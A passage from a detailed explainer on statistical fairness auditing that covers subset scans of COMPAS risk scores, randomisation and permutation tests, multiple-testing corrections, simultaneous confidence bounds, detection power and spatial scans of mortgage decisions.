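They suggest asking a policymaker to choose between two imaginary systems. The first has false positive rates of, say, 40% and 20% in two groups of equal size, or 30% on average. The second has the same rate in both groups. If the policymaker would accept a rate of up to 35% in the second system to avoid the disparity, the formula makes the cost of disparity equal to the cost of a false positive. λ is then 2 if false negatives are as costly as false positives, and 3 if they are twice as costly.

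The scan itself needs only a new expected rate. For each person who did not reoffend, this is

average false positive rate + λ × (person's risk − average risk)

Suppose the average false positive rate is 30% and the average risk is 40%. With λ = 1, someone with a 55% risk has an expected rate of 45%. With λ = 0, everyone's expected rate is 30%, and the method becomes the false positive scan from the start of the section. Larger values of λ can push the expected rate below 0% or above 100%, so the program has to keep it between those limits and correct for the resulting distortion.

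In a simulation based on the 51% and 49% example, the scan reliably found the higher-risk group when λ was below 50 and found almost nothing when λ was above 50. At 50, the two-point difference in risk justifies the whole disparity. The cut-off for λ fell to about 5 when individual risks varied by up to ten points on either side of the group averages, because the threshold no longer separated the groups completely.

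A second simulation inflated the predictions for one subgroup of COMPAS defendants. When the bias was subtle, the scan located the subgroup best at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0, groups with high base rates scored higher than that subgroup, while at large λ the scan treated the disparity as justified.

On the real COMPAS scores, the choice of λ decided whether there was anything to report. After each finding, Menghani and colleagues raised the subgroup's threshold enough to remove the unjustified disparity, then scanned again. The first three subgroups for false positives were roughly as follows, with their scores in brackets:

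| λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than five priors (135.7) | Under 25 (83.3) | Black and Native American defendants aged 25 and over with priors (47.9) |
| 1 | Black, Hispanic and Native American defendants with more than five priors and felony charges (9.2) | Women under 25 with felony charges (7.5) | Black defendants with no more than five priors (10.4) |
| 3 | None | None | None |

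The scan flagged the young women only after it allowed for base rates. Their false positive rate was less extreme than some other groups', but their risk was not much higher than average, so it justified less of the gap. The scores are much lower than at λ = 0, so the evidence is weaker.

Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether COMPAS has a problem, because one prefers λ = 1 and the other λ = 3. Menghani and colleagues suggest asking the people affected to help choose the value, or scanning with many values and publishing all the results. Publishing all the results is safer because an auditor could otherwise choose λ after seeing which value clears the model.

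The criterion also takes base rates as given. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, that group's recorded risk rises and the test allows more false positives for its members. A separate model estimates true risk, and it may have errors too. The scan compares a subgroup with everyone else, so it does not replace Conditional Bias Scan for questions such as whether Black women fare worse than similar women of other races.

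Changing the thresholds can reduce a disparity without changing the predictions. With a cut-off of 45% for everyone, the false positive rate in COMPAS was 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for non-Black defendants. Raising the cut-off to 50% for Black defendants and lowering it to 40% for others changed these rates to 34.3% and 32.5%. The true positive rates also became similar, at 62.8% and 61.0%. But this uses race to decide who gets a high-risk label, and it raises the false positive rate for non-Black defendants by nearly half.

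## Testing whether the highest-scoring subgroup could be chance

The ordinary p-value of the highest-scoring subgroup is misleading because the search picked that subgroup for its high score. In the example of 100 districts with 100 expected cases each, the best subset typically scores about 20 by chance. If an analyst had chosen that subset before seeing the counts, a score of 20 would have a p-value of about 1 in 8 billion.

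The remedy is the one Kulldorff and Nagarwalla used on maps, a randomisation test, which repeats the whole search on R datasets simulated under the null hypothesis. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of simulated highest scores at least as high as the real one) / (R + 1)

If 11 of 999 simulated datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.012. *A signature-based spatial scan statistic for functional data* (2025) credits this estimate to a 1957 paper by Dwass. The estimate works because, under the null hypothesis, the real dataset comes from the same process as the simulated ones. It is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being in the top 12.

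Neill, and Abolhassani and Prates, use a slightly different formula that counts only simulated scores strictly higher than the real one. This makes little difference when ties are rare, but a heavy complexity penalty can leave many datasets with a highest score of zero. Suppose the real score and 980 of 999 simulated scores are zero, and the other 19 are higher. The strict formula then gives p = 0.02, even though the scan found nothing.

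The p-value is also an estimate. If the true value is 0.012, an estimate from 999 simulations has a standard error of about 0.003, so a second run could easily give 0.008 or 0.016.

The simulated searches have to copy the real one, including the number of random restarts. An auditor who uses 500 restarts on the real data and ten on each simulated dataset will miss some of the highest simulated scores, which makes the p-value too low. The auditor also has to repeat any estimation or tuning on each simulated dataset, including the choice of a complexity penalty after looking at the results. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (2026) does this in a scan that compares cases with controls, relabeling the pooled observations at random and repeating both the estimation and the scan each time.

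If one search takes 90 seconds, searching the real data and 999 simulated datasets takes 25 hours on a single processor, although the simulations can run in parallel.

The Bonferroni correction is much faster. For 923,521 subgroups, it sets the p-value threshold at 0.05/923,521, or about 5 in 100 million, which corresponds to a score of about 14. But subgroups that share most of their members tend to score highly in the same datasets, so the highest score varies less than it would among the same number of separate groups. For all subsets of the 100 districts, Bonferroni requires a score of about 69, although only about 5% of datasets with no real excess have a highest score above 28. Boxer and colleagues reject Bonferroni because their scan would detect far less bias with it.

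### What each simulation assumes

Each kind of scan generates its simulated datasets differently, so each tests a different null hypothesis.

| Scan | How the auditor simulates a dataset | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Kulldorff's scan | Scatter the same number of cases in proportion to population | Everyone has the same risk |
| Expectation-based Poisson scan | Draw each count from a Poisson distribution with the baseline as its mean | Every baseline is correct |
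| Bias Scan | Draw each person's outcome using the predicted probability | Every predicted probability is correct |
| Conditional Bias Scan | Shuffle membership of the protected class | Membership makes no difference among comparable people |

Zhang and Neill call their significance test for Bias Scan a parametric bootstrap. Its null hypothesis is that the model's predicted probabilities are correct for everyone, so a model can violate it without treating any subgroup worse than another. Suppose a model gives 10,000 people a default probability of 0.20, and the true rate is 0.22 in every subgroup. With 2,200 defaults, the full dataset scores 12.2 before any search, and a subset may score higher by chance. A significant result would correctly show that the predictions are wrong, but the subgroup the scan returns would be no worse off than any other.

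Recalibrating the predictions before the scan removes this general error, but it also makes them fit the real outcomes more closely than the simulated ones. The highest scores from the simulations then tend to be too high, so the test may miss real bias. The auditor should therefore recalibrate the predictions to each simulated dataset before scanning it.

The first three simulations in the table also assume that people's outcomes are independent. Suppose each borrower has two loans that always default together, and the data lists each loan separately. Every subgroup then scores twice what it would with one row per borrower. The simulation draws the two loans' outcomes separately, so the simulated scores do not double, and a chance result can look significant. Less obvious dependence, such as a factory closure that makes many borrowers default at once, causes the same problem.

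On a map, the corresponding problem is overdispersion, in which counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If the variance of each count is twice its mean, the best subset of the 100 districts typically scores about 40 by chance. A scan that uses the Poisson threshold of 28 would then give a false alarm about nine times in ten.

### False alarms in real health data

Neill measured the effect by running the randomisation test on real data from Allegheny County without adding simulated outbreaks. The data covered 281 days of emergency visits and 377 days of shop sales, and the test used 100 simulated datasets for each day. A valid test at the 5% level should have raised an alarm on about 5% of days. The ranges below cover four ways of predicting the day's counts.

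| Data | Kulldorff's score | Expectation-based Poisson | Expectation-based Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits (respiratory) | 5% | 6–7% | 33–47% |
| Thermometer sales | 11–15% | 14–16% | 39–50% |
| Cough and cold medicine sales | 28–57% | 35–52% | 22–27% |
| Fever medicine sales | 19–36% | 33–42% | 20–25% |

Some of these alarms may have been genuine, since real illness also raises medicine sales, but illness is unlikely to explain alarms on half of all days. Part of the problem was the baseline, since adjusting Kulldorff's scan for the day of the week cut the alarm rate for cough and cold medicine from 54% to 28%. The Gaussian score, which might be expected to handle overdispersion better because it estimates each zip code's variance separately, reduced false alarms for cough and cold medicine but did much worse on emergency visits.

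The false alarms also made real outbreaks harder to detect. So many ordinary days had the lowest possible p-value, 1/101, that an outbreak could not stand out from them. With the simplest baseline, the expectation-based Poisson scan took an average of 6.4 days to detect a medium outbreak in cough and cold medicine sales when Neill set the threshold on the p-value, and 4.2 days when he set it on the score. Using 1,000 simulations instead of 100 only reduced the p-value threshold's average to 6.2 days.

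Neill also tried a shortcut proposed by Abrams and colleagues. It fits a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many values, to the simulated highest scores. This can give p-values far below 1/101 from only 100 simulations, so extreme days can again be distinguished from less extreme ones. For most scans and datasets, the delay disappeared. But the p-values were still wrong. Limiting false alarms in the same cough and cold data to one a month, or about 3% of days, required a p-value threshold of 3.7 × 10⁻¹³.

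He advises against using randomisation tests for this kind of surveillance when enough past data is available. He recommends instead running the scan on each past day, ideally for at least a year to cover seasons and holidays, and setting the threshold from the highest scores. If 5% of past days scored above 30, for example, a threshold of 30 gives about 5% false alarms whatever the distribution of the counts, but only if the present resembles the past.

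An auditor can use the same method to watch for new bias, for instance by comparing this month's highest score with those of previous months. It is a poor choice for a first audit because, if the model has always overestimated the risk of young women, their subgroup will have raised the past scores too, making the threshold too high to detect the bias. A first audit needs data simulated under the null hypothesis with realistic dependence, for example by drawing a single outcome for all of a borrower's loans.

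Thresholds also do not transfer well between datasets. To limit false alarms to one a month, Neill's simplest expectation-based Poisson scan needed a threshold of 6.7 for emergency visits and 68.6 for cough and cold medicine sales. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, found the same problem in a different kind of fairness audit, which compares pairs of similar people in simulated cities. At a nominal 5% level, a threshold borrowed from another population flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems. Setting the threshold by simulating a fair system in the audited population, with an allowance for legitimate geographic clustering, cut that rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, while the detection rate fell only from 27.4% to 22.4%.

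### Whether shuffling labels tests the right hypothesis

Shuffling doesn't require assuming a distribution for the outcomes, but it can test a stronger hypothesis than the auditor intends. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, that two groups' data have identical distributions, from a weak one, that the groups have the same value of some measure, such as an error rate. Shuffling gives an exact test of the strong hypothesis, but it can reject the weak one far too often even when it is true.

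Suppose a model's errors average zero in a group of 100 people and in another of 900, but their standard deviation is 3 in the small group and 1 in the large one. Shuffling mixes the groups, which reduces the small group's standard deviation to about 1.3. The real difference in means therefore varies about twice as much as the shuffled differences, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 36% of the time. Dividing each difference by its estimated standard error, recalculated after every shuffle, corrects this. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that a similar correction works in large samples for a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk.

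Conditional Bias Scan has a related problem. Boxer and colleagues' null hypothesis is that membership of the protected class is unrelated to the event among people with the same attributes and value of the conditioning variable. But their test shuffles membership over everyone, which also removes any link between membership and the other attributes, such as age, even though the null hypothesis allows such a link.

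In the example of borrowers who all repaid their loans, the protected class has 80 borrowers under 25 and the comparison group has 50. The scan estimates the expected false positive rate for those 80 from the other 50, then treats the estimate as exact. If the regression estimates a separate rate for each age group, the gap between actual and expected false positives has 1 + 80/50 = 2.6 times the variance that the score assumes. After shuffling, the protected class has 37 young borrowers on average and the comparison group has 93, so the factor falls to 1 + 37/93 = 1.4.

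Chance therefore produces higher scores for young borrowers in the real data than in the shuffled data. If they were the only subgroup in the scan, a nominal 5% test would give a false alarm about 11% of the time. Errors in the regression can raise this rate further, because they matter most when the two groups have different attributes, and shuffling makes the groups alike. Boxer and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that poor estimates on the shuffled datasets can make the scan miss real bias. Their main simulations measured how accurately the scan located planted bias, not how often it gave false alarms.

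Shuffling only among comparable people would match the null hypothesis better. In the example, the auditor would shuffle membership separately among the 130 young borrowers and the 220 older ones, so every simulated protected class would still have 80 young members. When there are many attributes, few people match exactly. The auditor could then estimate each person's probability of membership from the attributes and the conditioning variable, and draw new membership labels from those probabilities. The test would depend on those estimates, but it would preserve the link between membership and age.

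*KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, already uses a partial version of this, shuffling group labels only among patients with the same outcome. DiCiccio and colleagues explain that this restricted shuffling allows the groups to have different base rates. The test still assumes that, among patients with the same outcome, other attributes have the same distribution in every group.

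How often a test reports a difference also depends on the measure the audit compares. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes simulations in which a permutation test gave the correct 5% rate of false findings when the audit compared accuracy between groups of people, but was much more likely to report a difference when the audit compared predicted values.

### Several findings and repeated scans

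A significant result for the top subgroup does little to show whether the second and third on the list are also biased. The second is often almost the same subgroup, such as men under 25 with one district left out, and scores high because of the same people. To look for other biased subgroups, the auditor can correct the predictions for the first one and scan again, as Zhang and Neill did with COMPAS. If the auditor stops at the first scan that is not significant, the chance of reporting a false subgroup stays at roughly 5%, provided that each correction fully removes the bias it targets.

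Scanning in both directions, as Zhang and Neill did after refitting the COMPAS model, adds another test. To keep the chance of any false finding in this pair of scans below 5%, each p-value would have to be below 0.025. The result for men under 25 meets this threshold (p < 0.005), but the result for women charged with misdemeanours does not (p = 0.035), so calling it "significant" overstates the evidence.

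A randomisation test controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, within a single scan but not across several. Boxer and colleagues say that each protected class needs its own permutation test because the score threshold differs from class to class. That makes each test valid separately, but their main COMPAS results cover four protected classes and four types of scan. If there were no bias, 16 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.8 false findings on average.

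The chance of a false finding rises quickly with the number of scans. A bank that scans ten models in four ways runs 40 scans. If the scans are independent, each uses a 5% significance level, and none of the models is biased, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. For twelve monthly scans of one unbiased model, each on new data, the chance is 46%.

For 40 scans, Bonferroni lowers the threshold for each one to 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Scans usually overlap much less than subgroups do, so the correction loses less power across scans than it would across subgroups. But 999 simulations are too few at this threshold, because a scan is significant only if no simulated score is as high as the real one. With 9,999 simulations, up to 11 can be as high.

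If all the scans use the same records, the auditor can instead run all 40 on each simulated dataset and record the lowest of the 40 p-values. Comparing the real dataset's lowest p-value with these simulated ones gives a single test for the whole audit and accounts for any overlap between scans. Either way, the auditor has to count every scan, including those that found nothing and were left out of the final report.

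Another option is to search one part of the data and test the selected subgroups on held-out data. *SubROC* (2025) does this to find subgroups in which a classifier performs unusually well or badly. It compares each selected subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the held-out data that have the same size and balance of outcomes. It then applies a multiple-testing correction that remains valid however the subgroups overlap. The correction covers only the selected subgroups, not every candidate. Testing on held-out data also estimates the bias without the exaggeration that the search introduces. However, the search has fewer records to work with, so it may miss a biased subgroup.

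### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A randomisation test shows whether the null hypothesis is plausible, but not how large a subgroup's disparity might be. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, bound the disparity of every group in a collection so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with a chosen probability. An auditor can therefore pick the most worrying group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

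The disparity is the group's average on some measure, such as its false positive rate, minus a target, such as the rate for everyone. The method estimates its uncertainty with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the audit records at random, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity and record the largest amount by which any of them exceeds its original value, after scaling for group size.
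3. Repeat this many times, and find the value t that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.

Like a randomisation test, this uses the distribution of a maximum. But the resampled data keep whatever biases the real data have, so the method does not have to assume that the model is fair. With the scaling Cherian and Candès recommend, the lower bound for a group that makes up a share P of the records is

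observed disparity − t × (standard deviation of the measure) / √P

Without the scaling, the margin is proportional to 1/P², so a group with 10% of the records has a margin 25 times as wide as a group with 50%. The scaling reduces that ratio to 2.2. The formula applies to groups above a minimum share of the records, which is 1% in the examples. Below that share, the margins widen much faster.

The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the scaled bounds were correct in 81% of trials with 200 records and in 88% of trials with 1,600.

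Cherian and Candès use a looser standard to flag groups with an excessive disparity. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance of fairness. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m p-values from lowest to highest and finding the last one no higher than its rank times α/m, where α is the permitted rate. It flags that group and all those ranked before it. With 48 groups and a rate of 10%, the first p-value is compared with 0.002 and the tenth with 0.021. Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples, even when groups overlap, if the measure is yes-or-no and the target is known.

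They applied it to combinations of race, sex and age in COMPAS, looking for subgroups with false positive rates at least five points above average. It flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, and the disparity among Black defendants was concentrated in the younger ones. When they looked instead for subgroups whose labels were less predictive than average, it flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Like the scans, these results indicate that age matters as well as race, and they come with a stated error rate for the whole list of flagged subgroups.

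The scaled bounds are limited mainly by the number of groups, because the program must check every group in every resampled dataset. That is feasible for 48 groups, but ten attributes with five values each give about 8 × 10¹⁴ subgroups. For very large collections, Cherian and Candès suggest using half the data to choose a manageable list of groups and the other half to test them. A subset scan could produce that list from the first half.

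Most of the later work improves the tests for a fixed list of groups. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a calculation of how unevenly one would have to weight the records to make the disparities disappear. In their simulations, the new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap's. The bootstrap did no better with 8,000 records than with 2,000, so small samples cannot fully explain the shortfall. A simplified version of the new method cut the computing time for one set of simulations from 50 minutes to about two seconds.

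These simulations used at most ten groups, and the theorem on false flags requires groups that do not overlap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also compares flagging methods on separate groups, 26 of them with about 38 people each. Scanned subgroups overlap heavily, so these results do not apply to them directly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) addresses a different weakness. The usual large-sample approximations can fail when very few people share a combination of attributes.

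The two bounding methods also differ in what they call a certificate of fairness. Tang and colleagues issue one when the test finds no significant disparity. Suppose the average false positive rate is 20% and a group of 20 people has 8 false positives, a rate of 40%. An ordinary 95% interval for the disparity runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, which includes zero, so the group would get a certificate even though its rate may be three times the average. Cherian and Candès certify a group only when the data rule out a disparity above a chosen tolerance, so a group this small could hardly ever be certified.

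*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group without a significant disparity as unresolved, and reporting its size, its raw disparity and the smallest disparity the test could have detected. This is safer than counting the group as passing, which would let a company earn a certificate by supplying less data.

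## How small a bias can be found, and how well it is located

A significant scan is evidence that the null hypothesis is false, but the subgroup it returns may have the wrong boundaries, and the measured gap is usually too large. Both errors arise because the search tends to select people whose outcomes were extreme by chance.

### Why the winning gap is too large

Suppose 20 districts have 100 borrowers each, the model gives everyone a 20% probability of default, and the true rate is 25% everywhere. The true gap is five percentage points in every district. Chance typically moves a district's observed rate by about four points, so the highest of the 20 observed rates will be around 33%, a gap of 13 points. With 1,000 borrowers per district, the highest observed rate will typically be below 28%, a gap of less than eight points.

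The significance test adds to the exaggeration because only large observed gaps pass it. Under the Bonferroni correction, the test in the first example would flag the 100 young women only if at least 44 of them defaulted. If their true default rate were 35%, the true gap would be 15 points, but any dataset that raised an alarm would show a gap of at least 24.

Prates, Kulldorff and Assunção (2014), in *Relative risk estimates from spatial and space-time scan statistics*, found that when a scan of a map had little power, meaning a low probability of detecting the cluster, it overestimated the cluster's relative risk. With medium to high power, the error was negligible. The prospective space-time scan instead underestimated the risk, and the underestimate grew as power rose. An auditor who scans each month's predictions therefore can't assume that the reported gap is too high.

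The biases that Zhang and Neill found in their audits kept their direction but shrank in the held-out half of each dataset. Zhang and Neill do not report by how much. No standard correction would suit every audit, because how much a search exaggerates a bias depends on the number of people and the size of the search.

### Estimating the gap on held-out data

The remedy is to split the records at random, search one part, and measure the gap in the other without changing the subgroup's description. The second part was not used to choose the subgroup, so an ordinary confidence interval computed from it is valid.

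The two subgroups from the refitted COMPAS model are 1,101 men under 25 and 202 women charged with misdemeanours. If 57% of half the men (about 550) reoffended against a prediction of 50%, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 11 points. If 28% of half the women (101) reoffended against a prediction of 38%, the interval would run from about 1 to 19 points, so the overestimate could be trivial or severe.

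Splitting the records also makes the bias harder to find. Halving the records roughly halves the score of a real bias, but the score needed for significance hardly changes. The women's subgroup scored 16.0 with p = 0.035, so the 5% threshold was probably only a little lower. In a search of half the records, the same bias would score about 8 and the scan would probably miss it. Searching 70% of the records would raise the score to about 11, but the interval from the remaining 30% would be about 29% wider than with an even split. If the model is still in use, a better option may be to search all the existing records and estimate the gap from new ones.

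An interval estimated on held-out data describes the subgroup as the scan defined it. If the scan included some people whom the model treats correctly, the subgroup's average gap will understate the bias against the rest.

### How many people a bias must affect

When everyone in a subgroup has the same predicted probability p and the observed rate is r, the Bernoulli odds score simplifies to

F(S) = n × [r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))]

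The part in square brackets is the divergence between the observed and predicted rates. The score is therefore proportional to the number of people, n. When the gap between the two rates is small, the divergence is roughly (r − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so a gap half as large needs about four times as many people to reach the same score.

The following table assumes a predicted rate of 20% and a scan that needs a score of 10 for significance.

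| Observed rate | Score per 1,000 people | People needed | Surplus defaults among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.2 | 8,195 | 164 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 1,355 | 68 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 355 | 36 |
| 40% | 104.7 | 96 | 19 |

A mild bias affecting 5,000 people with an observed default rate of 22% produces 100 surplus defaults and scores 6.1, so the scan misses it. A severe bias affecting 100 people with a rate of 40% produces only 20 surplus defaults but scores 10.5. If the auditor had named the larger group in advance, its score would have a p-value of about 0.0002. Auditors should therefore run the scan and also test the main named groups separately, correcting for the number of those tests.

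The same gap is easier to detect when the outcome is rare. When the rate is two percentage points above the prediction, a score of 10 requires about 1,260 people if the prediction is 2%, compared with 8,195 if it is 20%.

*Effect of relative risk and cluster configuration on the power* (1993) found that the power of a scan along a timeline depended strongly on the sample size, the relative risk and the width. Zhang and Neill tested Bias Scan on synthetic tables with four attributes of six values each, adding 1.5 to the log-odds of 100 people. That raises a 20% risk to 53%, but a 95% risk to only 99%. When they spread the affected people over several related combinations of attributes, the scan detected the bias about 60% of the time.

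### When bias in the training data reaches the predictions

*Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) studies how bias in the training data passes through a model and becomes visible to Bias Scan. In differential sampling bias, the training records for one subgroup contain too many people with the outcome. This may happen because police stop some people more readily, or because a court uses a model trained on another jurisdiction's records. The bias multiplies the subgroup's odds of the outcome by Δ, so with Δ = 2, a true risk of 20% appears as 33%.

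Their first theorem assumes unlimited training data and a model that can learn the biased rates exactly. The auditor compares its predictions with outcomes in unbiased records. In a large audit, each member of the subgroup with true risk p then adds an average of

log(1 − p + Δp) − p log Δ

to the score. This is again the divergence between the true and predicted rates. For p = 0.2 and Δ = 2 it is 0.044, so 1,000 people score about 44.

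The second theorem gives a score that an unbiased model exceeds with probability of at most α:

h(α) = 0.202M + 0.523 z √M

Here M is the number of different combinations of attribute values in the audit data, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. With M = 100 the threshold is 28.8, close to the 28 for all subsets of 100 districts. The threshold does not depend on the number of records, but a biased subgroup's score rises as records are added, so the probability of detecting any Δ above 1 approaches 100%.

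The threshold is very cautious because it covers every subset of the M combinations, and Bias Scan searches far fewer. For four attributes with five values each, M is 625 and the threshold is 148, compared with about 14 under Bonferroni. If the biased subgroup has 1,000 people with a true risk of 20%, Δ must be about 3.4 to reach 148, which means a predicted risk of 46%. A Δ of 1.5, or a predicted risk of 27%, is enough to reach 14. The theorem proves that more data helps, but an auditor planning a sample size should simulate the threshold rather than use the theorem's.

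Ravishankar and colleagues tested the theory on COMPAS data from 7,214 defendants. They trained their own models on 80% of the records after oversampling reoffenders among either all women or white women, with Δ from 1 to 10. They then scanned the predictions for the other 20% and measured overlap, the number of people in both the biased subgroup and the flagged one divided by the number in at least one of them. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

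| Model | Bias against | Overlap when Δ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Women | About 1 |
| Random forest | Women | About 1 |
| Random forest | White women | About 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | White women | About 0.4 |
| Logistic regression with a term for white women | White women | About 1 |

The ordinary logistic regression could not represent a bias specific to white women. It learned a smaller bias against all women and another against all white people, so the errors in its predictions no longer matched the errors in its training data. The model did overestimate the risk of other people too, so the scan's low overlap is not really a failure. But the mismatch means that an auditor can't infer from a flagged subgroup which training records contained the errors.

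The second experiment used 760,489 New York police stops from 2008 to 2012 for suspected possession of a weapon. Ravishankar and colleagues estimated the chance of finding a weapon at each stop and treated stops with at least a 10% chance as a less biased alternative to actual practice. These accounted for 4.8% of stops but 46% of the weapons recovered. They then trained models to predict whether a stopped person was Black, adding increasing numbers of low-probability stops to the training data, and scanned the predictions only on high-probability stops. Whenever the training data included any low-probability stops, the scan returned the same subgroup, people under 70 outside the Bronx. With all of them included, Δ was 2.675.

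The subgroup's scores were consistently about 16% below the theoretical ones, probably because the theory assumes the same Δ for everyone in the subgroup. This is good evidence that the score tracks the amount of bias, but weaker evidence that the scan located the bias correctly, because the comparison used the scan's own result in place of the true subgroup, which nobody knew.

Both experiments also depend on audit records that are less biased than the training records. If police over-arrest a group in both sets of records, the predictions will match the recorded outcomes and the scan will not detect the bias.

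### Checking the edges

Locating a subgroup exactly takes more evidence than detecting it. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, prove that a related scan can identify exactly the people a treatment affects, but only under certain conditions and with enough data. *Detecting multiple spatial disease clusters* reports that, in simulations with five clusters on a map, one method found every affected region in 99.4% of runs when the relative risk was 1.5, 51.0% when it was 1.3, and 0.9% when it was 1.2. Even at 1.5, 76% of runs flagged at least one unaffected region. *A procedure to characterize geographic distributions of rare disorders in cohorts* found that its scans recovered more of a true cluster as the relative risk increased, with steep gains up to 1.7 and slower gains after that.

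The simplest check is to drop or add one attribute value at a time and recalculate the score. In the four-district example, dropping South from the best combination lowers the score from 7.36 to 6.09 and adding East lowers it to 5.96, but dropping North lowers it to 1.84. The evidence for including North is therefore much stronger than the evidence for including South or excluding East.

Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021), in *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, automate a similar check by swapping values inside the subgroup for values outside it. They scanned 337,078 patients with knee arthritis for unusually high rates of joint replacement, comparing outcomes with the average rather than with a model's predictions. The top subgroup contained 135,115 patients aged 55 to 64 in certain regions and employment categories, and scored 500.22. Swapping "Medicare retiree" for "other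 or unknown" lowered the score to 465.92, and the same swap for "early retiree" lowered it to 352.94, so early retirees mattered more to the finding.

Most swaps left the p-value at 0.0196, and only changes of age group removed significance. But 0.0196 is 1/51, the lowest possible p-value with 50 simulated datasets, so the p-value could not show the smaller changes. The drop in score is more informative. Mulang' and colleagues also conclude that the patients would not have had surgery if they had been in another age group. This does not follow, because a swap compares different people and gives no information about what would happen to the same people if they were older or younger.

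Other checks involve repeating the search:

- Search many random halves of the records and count how often each value appears in the top subgroup. Drawing records with repeats is less suitable because the scan counts copies of a person as separate evidence. A chance pattern in the full dataset will recur in many of the halves, so stability here is weaker evidence than held-out data.
- Move the cut points, for example from 25 to 23 or 27 for age, and see whether the same people remain in the subgroup.
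- Use new random restarts and save the subgroup where each one stops. Several may score within a point or two of the best.

The auditor can then report the values that nearly all the top subgroups share as the core of the finding and list the others as uncertain. These checks only affect how the subgroup is described, so the p-value should still come from the original search.

### What a scan that finds nothing leaves open

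A scan that finds no significant subgroup may have had little chance of detecting a real bias. If significance requires a score of 10, a subgroup of 100 people with a predicted default rate of 20% needs at least 40 defaults to reach it. That happens in about 2% of datasets if the subgroup's true rate is 30%, 54% if it is 40%, and 98% if it is 50%. With the same predicted rate, a subgroup of 1,000 people with a true rate of 30% would reach the threshold more than 99% of the time.

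The auditor can measure the whole scan's power by planting a bias. They simulate outcomes from the model's predictions, with the predicted odds in a chosen subgroup multiplied by Δ, and run the scan with its usual threshold. Repeating this for several subgroup sizes and values of Δ gives the smallest bias the scan would detect in, say, 80% of runs. The scan could also miss biases that this test does not cover, such as one along an attribute missing from the table or one that the recorded outcomes share.

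When an audit finds no biased subgroup, confidence bounds can limit how large a missed bias could be. Cherian and Candès give an example with 4,000 synthetic records and a model that predicts a range for each outcome, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. They took 1,275 overlapping intervals of an attribute running from 0 to 5 and bounded the model's success rate in all of them at once. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. The model could still fall well short of its 90% target in some of these intervals.

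## Auditing decisions by place

Kulldorff's scan can also search a map of a model's decisions, with approvals and refusals in place of cases and non-cases. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of audit for decisions such as mortgage lending. One of their aims was to detect redlining, in which lenders refuse people in certain neighbourhoods because of the residents' race.

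Spatial fairness means that a system's outcomes are independent of location. The approval rate inside any region should then equal the rate outside it. Only a system that approves everyone or no one could meet this requirement exactly, so the audit tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

### A scan of mortgage applications

The auditor first lists the regions to search, such as the cells of a grid or overlapping squares of many sizes. Each region gets the Bernoulli score for yes-or-no data, but a lower rate inside the region counts as much as a higher one. For the randomisation test, the program redraws every decision with the overall approval probability. If the result is significant, the program returns every region whose own score passes the threshold, starting with the highest-scoring. Sacharidis and colleagues state the decision rule backwards in their paper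 and slides, calling a system fair when the p-value is below the significance level, but their experiments use the correct rule.

The main experiment used 206,418 applications that Bank of America approved or refused in 2021. The bank approved 127,286 of them, or 62%. The public records give each applicant's census tract, so Sacharidis and colleagues placed applicants at the centre of their tract. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, the scan found 59 cells that were significant at the 0.005 level, which required a score of at least 9.6.

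The highest-scoring cell, in northern California, had almost 8,000 applications and a score of about 1,000. Its approval rate was 84%, so the strongest evidence of "unfairness" came from a place where applicants did unusually well. An auditor looking for disadvantaged neighbourhoods should scan only for low approval rates.

Sacharidis and colleagues also scanned 2,000 squares centred on 100 points, with sides from 0.1 to 2 degrees (roughly 10 to 200 kilometres). The scan flagged 700. Many overlapped, so the researchers kept the highest-scoring square at each centre and dropped overlapping ones, which left 28. These included a small area near Tampa with 473 applications and a larger one around Orlando with 4,783.

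In a second experiment, Sacharidis and colleagues trained a model to predict whether crimes in Los Angeles were serious, then compared its error rates across areas for 61,266 crimes that were. The model recognised 58% of them overall but only 51% of almost 3,000 in one part of Hollywood, one of five significant cells. This finding is easier to interpret than the mortgage result because every crime in the scan was serious, so a lower rate means more mistakes. However, some areas may have crimes that are harder to classify.

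### How boundaries change the finding

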